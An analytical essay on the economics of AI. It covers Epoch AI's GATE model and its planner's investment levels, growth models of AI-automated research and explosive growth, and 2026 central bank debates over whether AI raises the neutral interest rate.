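The whole world saves about 27% of its output, so spending 24% on AI would absorb nearly all of it unless people consumed much less. The planner's figure is 125 times Epoch AI's own estimate of spending on AI computing in 2024, which is $200 billion. In 2025, the five big technology companies mentioned in the section on the survey invested just under $500 billion, about a fiftieth of the planner's figure, and not all of that was for AI. Investment has kept rising since. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* put computing infrastructure's share of US GDP in June 2026 at double its level before the AI boom. Another doubling or two would still leave spending far below what the planner chooses.

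(When Epoch AI launched *GATE* in March 2025, it gave the planner's initial investment as 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion, and called that unrealistic. The figure of $25 trillion appeared in June.)

Potlogea and Ho justify the size of the investment by what AI could earn. The world's workers are paid about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so developing it even a few years sooner might be worth an enormous sum. The value of that sum today depends on the interest rate. At 5%, $50 trillion due in ten years is worth $31 trillion today. If consumption grew by 20% a year in the meantime, GATE's settings would imply a rate of 34% (5 + 1.45 × 20), and the same $50 trillion would be worth $2.7 trillion. GATE's planner takes this effect into account, but an argument based on the $50 trillion alone may leave it out.

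GATE already includes bottlenecks in chip production, which would be an obvious explanation for the shortfall. With the model's starting values, raising chip spending from $200 billion to $25 trillion buys only about four times as many chips, and the increase is still worthwhile for the planner. But GATE leaves out the time needed to expand production. A chip factory takes about two years to build, whereas in the model anyone who pays enough gets the chips at once. If no amount of money could have bought that many chips in 2025, much of the planner's spending that year would have been impossible.

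Companies also can't capture all the benefits of their research. When a laboratory discovers a better algorithm, its competitors soon copy it. GATE's optional *R&D wedge* models this by making the planner underestimate the returns to research. With the wedge at 10, the planner counts each dollar of research as ten cents. Potlogea and Ho found that this barely changed investment in 2025, and concluded that uncaptured benefits can't be the whole explanation.

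That conclusion is too strong, because the wedge applies only to research. The planner still counts every benefit of a new data centre, including lower prices for customers, whereas a real company counts only its own profit, which competition between AI companies could keep small. Davidson had the same worry about whether AI companies could raise money for larger training runs. A wedge on chips might reduce investment far more than the wedge on research does.

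The second add-on makes the planner uncertain about how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner sees an even chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks. Together with the R&D wedge, this uncertainty lowers initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still over $16 trillion. The planner learns that AI can do more than 30% of tasks only when it passes that level, and then invests with full confidence.

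Real investors are uncertain about much more than the planner, who knows exactly how much compute each task will take. Epoch AI's own range for the compute needed for full automation spans a factor of 100 million. If the true requirement were at the top of that range, an investor who bought $25 trillion of chips would see most of them wear out before they automated anything. Unlike the planner, a company can also go bankrupt if it invests five years too early. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may expect regulation or special taxes on AI profits, or may find it hard to believe that the world will change so much.

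The GATE paper says it can't identify the main cause of the shortfall, but suggests that the shortfall should make people somewhat more inclined to believe that the world invests too little in AI, after allowing for AI's dangers. The evidence for this is weak. The model's planner has knowledge and benefits that no investor has, and the add-ons remove only part of either advantage. The 50-fold shortfall is therefore better evidence that GATE describes investors badly than that investors are wrong. Dean's projection from factory capacity, which uses no theory of investment, looks much more realistic for near-term spending.

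### An interest rate without a market

GATE includes all four links of the loop described in the first section, which few other models do, but it has no markets. Epoch AI used a planner instead so that it wouldn't have to guess how AI companies will compete, and *GATE* acknowledges that the model therefore can't produce prices, wages or interest rates.

The planner's choices still imply an interest rate, which follows the Ramsey rule. With consumption growing by 30% a year, the default settings imply a real rate of 48.5% (5 + 1.45 × 30). If markets were competitive and complete, and research had no spillovers, free lending and borrowing would lead to the same rate and the same investment. Users can change both of the planner's preference settings, so they could directly test whether timelines need an interest rate by measuring how much a higher required return would delay automation. At launch,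 Epoch AI ranked the task formula and the returns to research above either preference setting, and it planned a sensitivity analysis to show which assumptions matter most.

The implied rate leaves out most of what makes finance difficult. The model has no banks or bondholders who could refuse to lend, and no risk premium that could jump when investors lose confidence. It also has no money, and therefore no inflation or central bank, and no government borrowing from the same savers.

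GATE also omits productivity growth outside AI. In the model, AI can improve chips and its own software, but it can't discover a drug or a better way to run a factory. Epoch AI left this out partly because including it often makes growth accelerate without limit, and the planner's problem then has no sensible solution. GATE's long-run growth is therefore too low if AI speeds up research in general, as it does in growth models where AI automates research.

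Critics disagree about whether GATE predicts too much growth or too little. According to Potlogea and Ho, sceptics object that it ignores slow adoption, a shortage of robots and monopoly power, all of which would slow growth. Some AI researchers consider it far too conservative, because AI can't rapidly improve itself in GATE unless the whole economy also grows implausibly fast, by more than 1,000% a year. The omissions the two groups point to needn't cancel out, because slow adoption and a shortage of robots would matter most in the next few years, while faster research would matter mostly later. Criticism from both sides is therefore not evidence that GATE is about right.

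One economist who reviewed the model objected to the fixed value of ρ. AI that does routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but better AI might replace or supervise them, so AI and human labour could stop complementing each other. *GATE* concedes that a single constant can't represent this. The model also omits training data, which may run short before computing power does.

The model is least reliable once AI can do everything people do. GATE assigns no extra value to AI that surpasses people, so the planner stops all training at that point. Epoch AI warns that the model probably makes poor predictions near full automation and afterwards, which is also roughly when it predicts the most dramatic growth rates.

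## Growth models in which AI automates research

GATE limits AI's research to chips and software, but growth economists have built models in which AI speeds up research more widely. These models start from the research equation in the first section.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Without its constant, that equation is

growth of A = A^(−β) × R^λ

where A is productivity and R is research input. If R stays fixed, growth slows as A rises, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. Growth stays steady only if research input keeps expanding, and in the long run it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of R. Economists call this *semi-endogenous growth*. Research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, which ultimately depends on population.

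AI could break this dependence on population. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so R rises in step with A and the equation becomes

growth of A = A^(λ−β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so it gradually falls toward zero.

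In the accelerating case, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date, called a *singularity*. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, has to slow growth before then. The date depends heavily on the initial growth rate, so accelerating growth does not imply that the singularity is near. With these values of λ and β, productivity that initially grows at 2% a year takes 500 years to reach the singularity, while software efficiency that initially grows at 70% a year, as in GATE, takes 19 years.

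Estimates of λ/β don't settle the first question for AI software. Whitfill and co-authors used 0.95 for OpenAI, and Epoch AI gives two values for GATE, 0.44 and 1.25, which are on either side of 1. For productivity in the whole US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) cites an estimate of 0.32, far too low for this loop to sustain itself.

### What earlier models found

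Help can come from the rest of the economy, because higher productivity raises output, and higher output pays for more machines and more research. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then explodes if

λ/β + α > 1

where α is the exponent on capital in the production function. With λ/β at 0.32 and α at a third, the sum is 0.65, which fits an economy that has grown steadily for a century. If machines can do people's work, α rises towards 1, and any value above 0.68 is enough. After weighing nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

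Much of this literature builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation and found that growth could stay modest even when machines did nearly everything, because the few remaining human tasks limited overall output. The rate of automation was exogenous in their model.

One might expect people to save less as they grow richer, which would starve the boom of investment. Trammell and Korinek show that this can't stop the acceleration if machines can replace workers and keep getting better at a steady rate. Turned around, the Ramsey rule gives the growth in consumption that savers choose at a given interest rate:

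g = (r − ρ) / σ

The interest rate equals the return on machines, which rises without limit, so g does too. A high σ slows growth at every point but doesn't prevent it from accelerating. This can be avoided only if σ itself rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer.

Korinek and Suh also include a household that decides how much to save. They find that wages collapse once machines can do every task, however much the household saves. When they add a research sector that AI can automate, output can reach a singularity.

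### Feedback between research sectors

The equation with a single A treats all research as one activity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) replace it with a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, which they call the technological feedback loop. For example, better software helps to design better chips, which run more automated software researchers. In the economic feedback loop, higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

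A simplified version with two sectors shows how the pieces combine. Suppose that better software and better chips both make artificial researchers more productive in each sector, and that the number of human researchers stays fixed. Each sector then contributes its own λ/β multiplied by the share of its research that AI does. The numbers here are invented:

| Loop | Contribution | Running total |
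|---|---|---|
| Software research, fully automated, λ/β = 0.7 | + 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chip research, 5% automated, λ/β = 5 | + 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Stock of chips rises 0.1% for each 1% improvement in AI | × 1.1 | 1.045 |

Growth explodes if the total exceeds 1. None of these loops would be enough alone, but together they just pass that threshold. A little automation can have a large effect in a sector where ideas get harder to find only slowly.

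Davidson and his co-authors set their simulation to match trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, it reaches a singularity within six years. Starting from software growth of 70% a year, that would require λ to exceed β by about 0.3, which is much stronger feedback than in the earlier example, where λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

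A technology forecaster (Davidson) and three economists (Halperin, Houlden and Korinek) wrote the paper, which makes it a clear exception to the claim that the two fields work separately.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden. It puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress without the others at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips has the highest odds and also needs the most factories, so it probably depends most on the cost of capital.

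### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also let automation produce ideas that lead to more automation, but in their main simulations growth changes little for decades. This is because the scarcest tasks limit output, an effect they call *weak links*, which is a stronger version of the Baumol effects in GATE.

The strength of this effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. At 1 or above, an infinite amount of one task would be enough to make total output infinite. Below 1, if machines did a set of tasks in unlimited quantities, output would be multiplied by

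(1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

where s is those tasks' share of GDP and e is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited machine labour for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by a little under a fifth. With the elasticity implied by GATE's settings, about 0.6, the same formula gives a rise of 87%.

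The history of computing supports a low elasticity of substitution. Jones notes that a phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as a device from the early 1970s could hold, yet payments to information technology are still only a few percent of US output. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have shifted much more of their spending to it.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines had taken over each one. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over roughly 1.7% of the tasks people still did. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Had automation stopped in 1950, TFP growth since then would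 have been at least 87% lower.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". In their own checks, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation reduces the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 points to 0.1. The forecast for the next 50 years therefore relies heavily on a language model's estimates of when machines took over particular tasks.

They ran the model forward twice, once with the whole economy following its past pattern and once with every industry improving like the computer industry. They summarise the feedback in a number, Φ, which combines λ/β (a third in their model) with the effect of ideas on machines and workers. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Otherwise it eventually settles at

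Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

| | Past pattern continues | All industries improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long run | 19% | infinite income around 2060 |

Even the slow version ends with growth of 19% a year, close to the rate in Korinek and Suh's automated economy. But the transition is so slow that income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. For the first 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. In the fast version, the explosion does not happen if people keep some tasks forever. Jones's slides from May 2026 have newer figures, in which growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040.

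### Why one model takes six years and the other takes decades

The most important difference between the models is whether AI can automate research ahead of everything else. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people produce ideas with the same goods they consume, so a single process automates the production of both. This means AI can't take over software research while people still do most of the work in hospitals and on building sites. Davidson and his co-authors treat software research as a separate sector, which AI can automate completely while automation elsewhere is only 5%. Their assumption seems more realistic for software, because writing and testing code involves few physical tasks. It seems less realistic for chips and drugs, which people have to make and test.

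The six-year figure also depends on the assumption that AI already does all software research, while Jones and Tonetti try to predict how quickly automation will spread. Both results could hold if full automation of software research is still decades away. The values used for how hard it is to find ideas differ too, because Jones and Tonetti take theirs from the history of the whole economy rather than the history of AI.

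Even a singularity in AI research might not cause explosive GDP growth, because the supply of robots, power stations and human carers could still limit output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the date of automation matters more than the elasticity. Once people no longer do any essential tasks, slow improvement in human work can't hold back output, whatever the elasticity. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human worker around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, whereas the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model implies that such robots will arrive in the 2040s or later. The argument is right about how the model works, but the 2030 date is much less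 certain because it extends METR's trend in software tasks to physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous robot-car race in 2005.

### The data that could decide

Part of the dispute is measurable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the software loop would have to be to sustain itself. The group includes Halperin, Trammell and Whitfill, so it also spans both fields. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive to offset the rising difficulty of the next improvement. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

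At 9%, progress would slow if companies stopped adding chips and staff. But Cunningham and his co-authors find that the figure has been rising, and they describe the calculation as rough. They also wrote two months before METR estimated Anthropic's progress. METR's estimate suggests a stronger loop but doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold.

Engineers' reports may not be the right measure either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In the simple equation, the two are interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. If that is wrong, running more copies of a system will not make up for the tasks it can't do, and R will rise more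 slowly than A.

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish three things:

- how fast their algorithms are improving
- how they divide research spending among staff, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers
- what share of technical advances AI produces

The division of research spending would be an especially good test of weak links. As AI labour gets cheaper, the share of research budgets spent on human judgement or experiments should rise if that input is the bottleneck and fall if AI can replace it. A company could run this test with figures it already has, though it would have to account for changes in its strategy.

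For the wider economy, the equivalent evidence is the yearly rate at which machines take over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from current AI. A rate that stayed near 2% through the late 2020s would favour their slow version, while a rate above the 4% they found in computing would favour a much faster one.

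### Saving and interest rates in the new models

These models explain how AI progress and output reinforce each other, which most earlier work on either side left out. They do less to explain how much people invest:

| Model | Saving and investment | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | higher output finances research | absent from the condition for explosive growth |
| Jones and Tonetti | investment fixed at 20% of GDP, research at a constant share | production determines the return on capital, but investment doesn't respond to it |
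| Cunningham and colleagues | computing power fixed in the basic model; higher output pays for more in an extension | absent from the condition for self-sustaining acceleration |

Jones and Tonetti's fast version holds the investment rate fixed, so it leaves out how people would respond to higher returns on capital. When growth is about 3%, investing 20% of GDP maintains a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. If growth stayed at 10%, the same investment rate would maintain a stock worth only 1.3 years of output. Capital would be scarcer, and its yearly return after depreciation would rise from about 10% to 23%. With impatience at 1%, people would choose to keep investing 20% if σ were about 2.2. If σ were 1, they would want to invest much more, and the economy would grow faster than in the simulation.

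Growth also depends on saving in Erdil and Besiroglu's review. In a version of their model without technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. At their estimated cost of $15,000, growth of 30% requires a saving rate of 20%, similar to past rates in Western countries. At twice that cost, it requires 32%. They treat s as an input to the model.

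Economists have a reason to leave saving out when they ask only whether growth will explode, because halving the research budget at every date in the single research equation doesn't change whether λ is larger than β. But it would delay the explosion. With λ at 0.6, growth would be a third slower at every level of A, so a singularity six years away would be about nine years away. Leaving saving out therefore matters much more when these models are used to forecast an AI timeline.

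Windfall Trust describes a model of AI companies' investment that includes saving and interest rates, which the models above omit. Even in its mild scenario, the AI sector grows from about 3% to 8% of GDP and adds around five percentage points to GDP by 2030. The transformative scenarios depend on further productivity booms, each with a 50% chance of arriving in a given year, so the forecaster still has to supply the probability of a breakthrough.

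## Central banks and the neutral interest rate in 2026

In 2026, central bankers argued publicly about whether AI was a reason to lower or raise interest rates. Growth economists can leave interest rates out of their models of AI, but central banks have to set them every few weeks. The minutes of the Federal Reserve rate-setting committee's June 2026 meeting mention AI more than 20 times, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). The minutes from a year earlier mention it once.

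Kevin Warsh argued for lower interest rates before he became chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in May 2026. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that AI would hold inflation down by making the economy more productive. If companies can produce more at the same cost, prices rise more slowly, and the Fed can cut rates without losing control of inflation. This argument suited President Trump, who wanted lower rates and chose Warsh for the post.

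Other Fed officials had disagreed before Warsh took over. In a speech on 6 February 2026, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson argued that a lasting rise in productivity growth would, other things equal, raise the neutral rate. On 17 February, Governor Michael Barr said that "the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) pointed out that this put them at odds with the administration and its nominee.

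Lisa Cook, also a Fed governor, said in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026) that the neutral rate might already be higher than before the pandemic, because companies were spending heavily on data centres and chips in anticipation of future gains. She added that the increase could reverse once the gains had arrived, or if AI made incomes more unequal.

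### Inflation and the neutral rate in one formula

A rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows how both sides could be right:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × output gap

Here r* is the neutral real rate, and the output gap is how far output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Many central banks use the rule as a reference, but none follows it mechanically. If r* is 1%, inflation is 3.2% and the output gap is zero, the rule gives a policy rate of 4.8%.

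Warsh's argument was about AI's effect on inflation, and Jefferson's was about its effect on r*. Under the rule, the policy rate falls by 0.75 points if AI lowers inflation by half a point, and rises by one point if AI raises r* by one point. AI would therefore have to lower inflation by two thirds of a point to offset each point it added to r*.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how long the productivity gains last. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, explains this with a textbook model in which the neutral rate rises and falls with expected growth. Alberto Musalem runs the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. His two cases are easier to follow with numbers, which are invented here and assume that σ in the Ramsey rule is 1:

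- Productivity jumps by 1%, but a tenth of the gain fades each year. People then expect growth to be 0.1 points lower next year, so the neutral rate falls by 0.1 points.
- Productivity *growth* rises by one point, and a tenth of that extra growth fades each year. People expect growth to be 0.9 points higher next year, so the neutral rate rises by 0.9 points.

Musalem concludes that a short-lived improvement in productivity tends to lower inflation and perhaps interest rates, while a persistent one may raise both, because people who expect to be richer start spending at once. The first case doesn't fit AI very well, since companies rarely lose the ability to use a technology, so a one-time gain that lasts is a more natural assumption. Once such a gain has arrived, it doesn't change expected growth, and therefore doesn't change the neutral rate.

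An expected productivity gain matters a good deal for the neutral rate before it arrives. Economists use the term *news shock* for information about the future that changes behaviour today, and Musalem thinks AI currently works like one. Suppose people learn that AI will make the economy 3% more productive, spread evenly over the next three years. Expected growth and the neutral rate both rise by one percentage point for that period, then return to their old levels. Cook's reversal follows the same pattern, except that greater inequality could push the neutral rate below its starting point, because wealthy households save a larger share of their income.

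It is less clear how a central bank should respond to job losses caused by AI. Normally, when unemployment rises, the central bank lowers rates to increase demand for workers. Cook warned that this might not work if AI had caused the unemployment, because the economy could be growing strongly with little spare capacity. Extra demand would then mostly raise prices. But if people who lost their jobs cut their spending sharply, demand would fall and lower rates would help. A central bank would have to judge which was happening from incomplete data.

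| Channel | Neutral rate | Inflation | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build data centres | up | up | now |
| Higher share prices encourage households to spend | up | up | while share prices stay high |
| People who expect higher incomes save less | up | up | before the gains arrive |
| AI makes production cheaper | little change | down | once many firms use it well |
| Productivity keeps growing faster | up | up or down | as long as the faster growth lasts |
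| AI replaces workers | unclear | unclear | during the transition |
| Income shifts to people who save more | down | down | gradually |

Most of the upward pressure on interest rates comes early, before most of the downward pressure. Someone who thinks AI will eventually allow lower rates can therefore support raising them now, which is roughly what Warsh went on to do.

### Whether productivity had already risen

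Warsh's original argument depended on evidence that AI was already raising productivity, which Musalem didn't find. Staff at his bank used a *regime-switching* model, in which productivity growth alternates between a fast phase and a slow one, to estimate which phase the economy was in. They put the probability of the fast phase at 25% for the first quarter of 2026. Growth in output per hour had slowed to 0.8%, from 1.6% in the previous quarter.

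A model like this is slow to recognise a new phase because a few good quarters look much like noise. The 25% is stronger evidence that a productivity boom was still uncertain than that there was no boom. That uncertainty still matters to a central bank, because if it cuts rates in anticipation of a boom that doesn't come, inflation stays high and the public may stop expecting it to return to 2%. Waiting does less harm, since the Fed can cut later.

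Supporters of lower rates often cite the 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan recognised that computers were raising productivity and did not raise rates even though growth looked too fast. Musalem points out that the productivity gains didn't lead the Fed to cut rates either. The policy rate stayed above 5% while inflation fell from about 3% towards 2%, so the real policy rate was above 3%. Greenspan also had help from a shrinking budget deficit, expanding world trade and falling commodity prices. In September 2026, even after the Fed had raised its rate to about 3.9%, inflation of 3.6% left a real rate of only 0.3%. The precedent supports waiting to raise rates, but not cutting them when the real rate is already that low.

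### How large the boom is

The five largest investors in AI data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, and forecasters expect them to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 70% a year. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, compares the 2027 figure with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion, of which it would be nearly a fifth. The true share is somewhat lower because the companies also build data centres abroad.

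A surge in AI investment should push interest rates up, but McKay finds that private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because housing investment has fallen as AI investment has grown. He notes that a country with an opportunity as good as AI would be expected to invest more, and that the United States so far hasn't. The Minneapolis Fed concludes that AI is heating up the economy only moderately.

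The flat total is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the supply of savings hardly responds to interest rates, AI companies can invest more only by outbidding other borrowers. Interest rates then rise and builders put up fewer houses, so total investment barely changes even though AI has raised rates considerably. The Minneapolis Fed mentions that data centres may be drawing funds away from housing and that they raise construction costs, but it attributes the weakness in housing mainly to high rates, which it says reflect the fight against inflation. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how much housing investment would have fallen without the AI boom.

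Cristina Arellano, also at the Minneapolis Fed, gives a better reason to expect a modest effect. The technology sector produces about 15% of US output but accounts for only 7% of consumption, and the neutral rate depends on consumption growth. If the sector grew ten percentage points faster, it would directly add 1.5 points to output growth but only about 0.7 points to consumption growth, which would raise the neutral rate by the same 0.7 points if σ is 1. This holds while the sector mostly sells equipment to other companies. If the equipment later makes everything else cheaper, consumption will grow faster too, and people who expect that may start spending early.

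The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman considers the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

Under the Taylor rule, output 0.6% above what the economy can sustain raises the recommended policy rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about one ordinary rate rise. Inflation 1.2 points above target raises it by 1.8 points. This comparison suggests that AI was a noticeable influence on interest rates in 2026 but not the main one. The 0.3-point estimate assumes that the AI boom has added to demand but not yet to capacity. It also leaves out any effect on the neutral rate or on the prices of particular goods, such as memory chips and electricity.

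### Who pays for it

How companies finance the boom affects what the Fed can do about it. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought the boom might end in a bust but probably not in a systemic crisis, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. The US housing bubble did so much damage in 2008 because it rested on excessive debt, whereas the largest AI investors were funding much of their spending from profits. He also said, four months before Jefferson and Barr gave their speeches, that AI investment was raising demand and inflation without matching gains in productivity.

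Debt has since become more important. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds the month Gourinchas spoke, and arranged about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Two BIS studies, listed in Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence*, describe the dangers. One is about how the race to invest could turn the boom into a bust, because companies have committed too much and some of the financing is circular. In a circular deal, a chip-maker might invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, so sales look strong even if final customers are paying little. The other is about *private credit*, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Funds that have lent heavily to software companies could lose money if AI disrupts those companies' business.

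The neutral rate is about the same whether a company borrows to build a data centre or uses its own cash, because profits spent on the data centre can't also go to shareholders, who might have lent them to someone else. But the more the industry relies on borrowing, the more the Fed can influence how fast it builds.

So far, optimism about AI has made higher policy rates less effective at restraining the economy. The BIS found in June 2026 that this optimism had encouraged investors to take risks and kept financial conditions loose around the world, despite wars and uncertain trade policy. When share prices are high and lenders are eager, companies can raise money easily even at a higher policy rate. A central bank then has to raise its rate further to get the same effect, which in practice is much like a higher neutral rate.

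### The rate rises of autumn 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%. It was the first rise in three years, and Warsh joined a unanimous vote. The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates in search of ‘timelier’ drop in inflation* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the inflation behind the decision to import tariffs, an energy shock after the start of the war with Iran, and capital spending from the AI boom. Sixteen of the 18 policymakers expected at least one more rise by the end of the year.

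Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, explained the rate rise by saying that inflation was too high and had been for more than five years. He mentioned robust capital investment and strong productivity growth, but didn't name AI or the neutral rate. The Fed would probably have raised rates in 2026 even without an AI boom, because of the energy shock and the tariffs. The decision is therefore weak evidence about who was right in February, though it shows that hopes of future productivity were not enough to stop a rise.

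A month later, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, Warsh said more explicitly that AI was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" before it reached the supply side (Almazora, 2026, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*). He now agreed with Cook on the order of these effects. He still expected AI to raise productivity in the medium term, but warned that the path would be very bumpy. A Fed task force on AI, productivity and jobs planned its first public hearing for November.

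Officials from other central banks expressed similar concerns in Bangkok, according to a Reuters report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026). Martins Kazaks, who sits on the ECB's governing council, said that the world was competing for capital and that AI investment was one of the main reasons capital had become more expensive. Lesetja Kganyago, the governor of South Africa's central bank, was sure the neutral rate had risen but not by how much. Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, expected rates to be perhaps slightly higher on average. The Bank of Japan had gone further and cited AI-related demand as one reason for its recent rate rises.

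Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said AI investment was offsetting the damage from expensive energy, and urged central banks to keep policy tight where inflation persisted. AI investment and expensive energy have opposite effects on growth, but both add to inflation, which makes them harder for a central bank to respond to than if one were pushing prices down.

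At its next meeting, on 28 October, the Fed left its rate unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another rise. According to Gioino (2026), this was the first time since 1992 that a governor and a regional president had dissented together. Warsh said that capital spending, led by high-tech investment, had reached a historically high share of GDP. This is consistent with McKay's flat total for investment, because that total also includes housing.

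### Has AI raised the neutral rate?

Long-term interest rates have risen with the policy rate. The yield on 10-year US government bonds passed 5% on 14 September, its highest in 19 years, and stood at 5.07% on 3 December. The yield on 10-year inflation-linked bonds was 2.93% that day, according to *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 第一财经. The 2.1-point difference is roughly the inflation investors expect over ten years, so they seem to trust the Fed to control inflation. More than half of the 5.07% is therefore a real return. The 30-year real yield reached 3.31%, about 0.6 points higher than at the end of March.

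A real yield this high is consistent with a higher neutral rate but doesn't measure it, because the yield also includes a term premium and investors' forecast of how long the Fed will keep policy tight. *Can fiscal, AI, or monetary news explain the rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines whether news about government finances, AI or monetary policy explains the recent rise in the neutral rate.

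Public debt is a strong alternative to AI as an explanation for high bond yields. The US, Japanese and German governments are borrowing heavily for defence, industry and energy, and they compete with the builders of data centres for the same savings. Yields are also high in countries with small AI industries. On 27 November, 10-year government bonds yielded 5.20% in Britain and 3.28% in Germany, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). This evidence isn't decisive, because capital moves between countries and an American boom can raise rates in Europe. Andrews and Farboodi found that US yields fell around major AI model releases, which is more direct evidence against AI as the main cause. But their data end in 2025, before the largest part of the investment boom, and investors may learn little from a model release about how much companies will borrow.

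Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, thought in October that AI was still far from raising the euro area's neutral rate, as Bentzien reported in *Lane* (2026). Kazaks, who also helps to set the ECB's interest rates, had called AI a main cause of expensive capital. Both could be right if the market's cost of capital differs from the neutral rate. Most AI investment is in the United States, Japan and other parts of Asia, so Europe has seen relatively little of the extra demand. European borrowers may pay more because investors can earn higher returns elsewhere, while weak demand at home still calls for a low policy rate. If savings moved freely enough between countries, though, the gap between the two rates would not last long.

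This uncertainty is unlikely to go away soon. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reports that during three days of discussion at the ECB's conference in Sintra, Portugal, nobody could confidently say whether AI would make setting interest rates easier or harder. Estimates of the neutral rate depend on past relationships between output, inflation and interest rates that AI may be changing.

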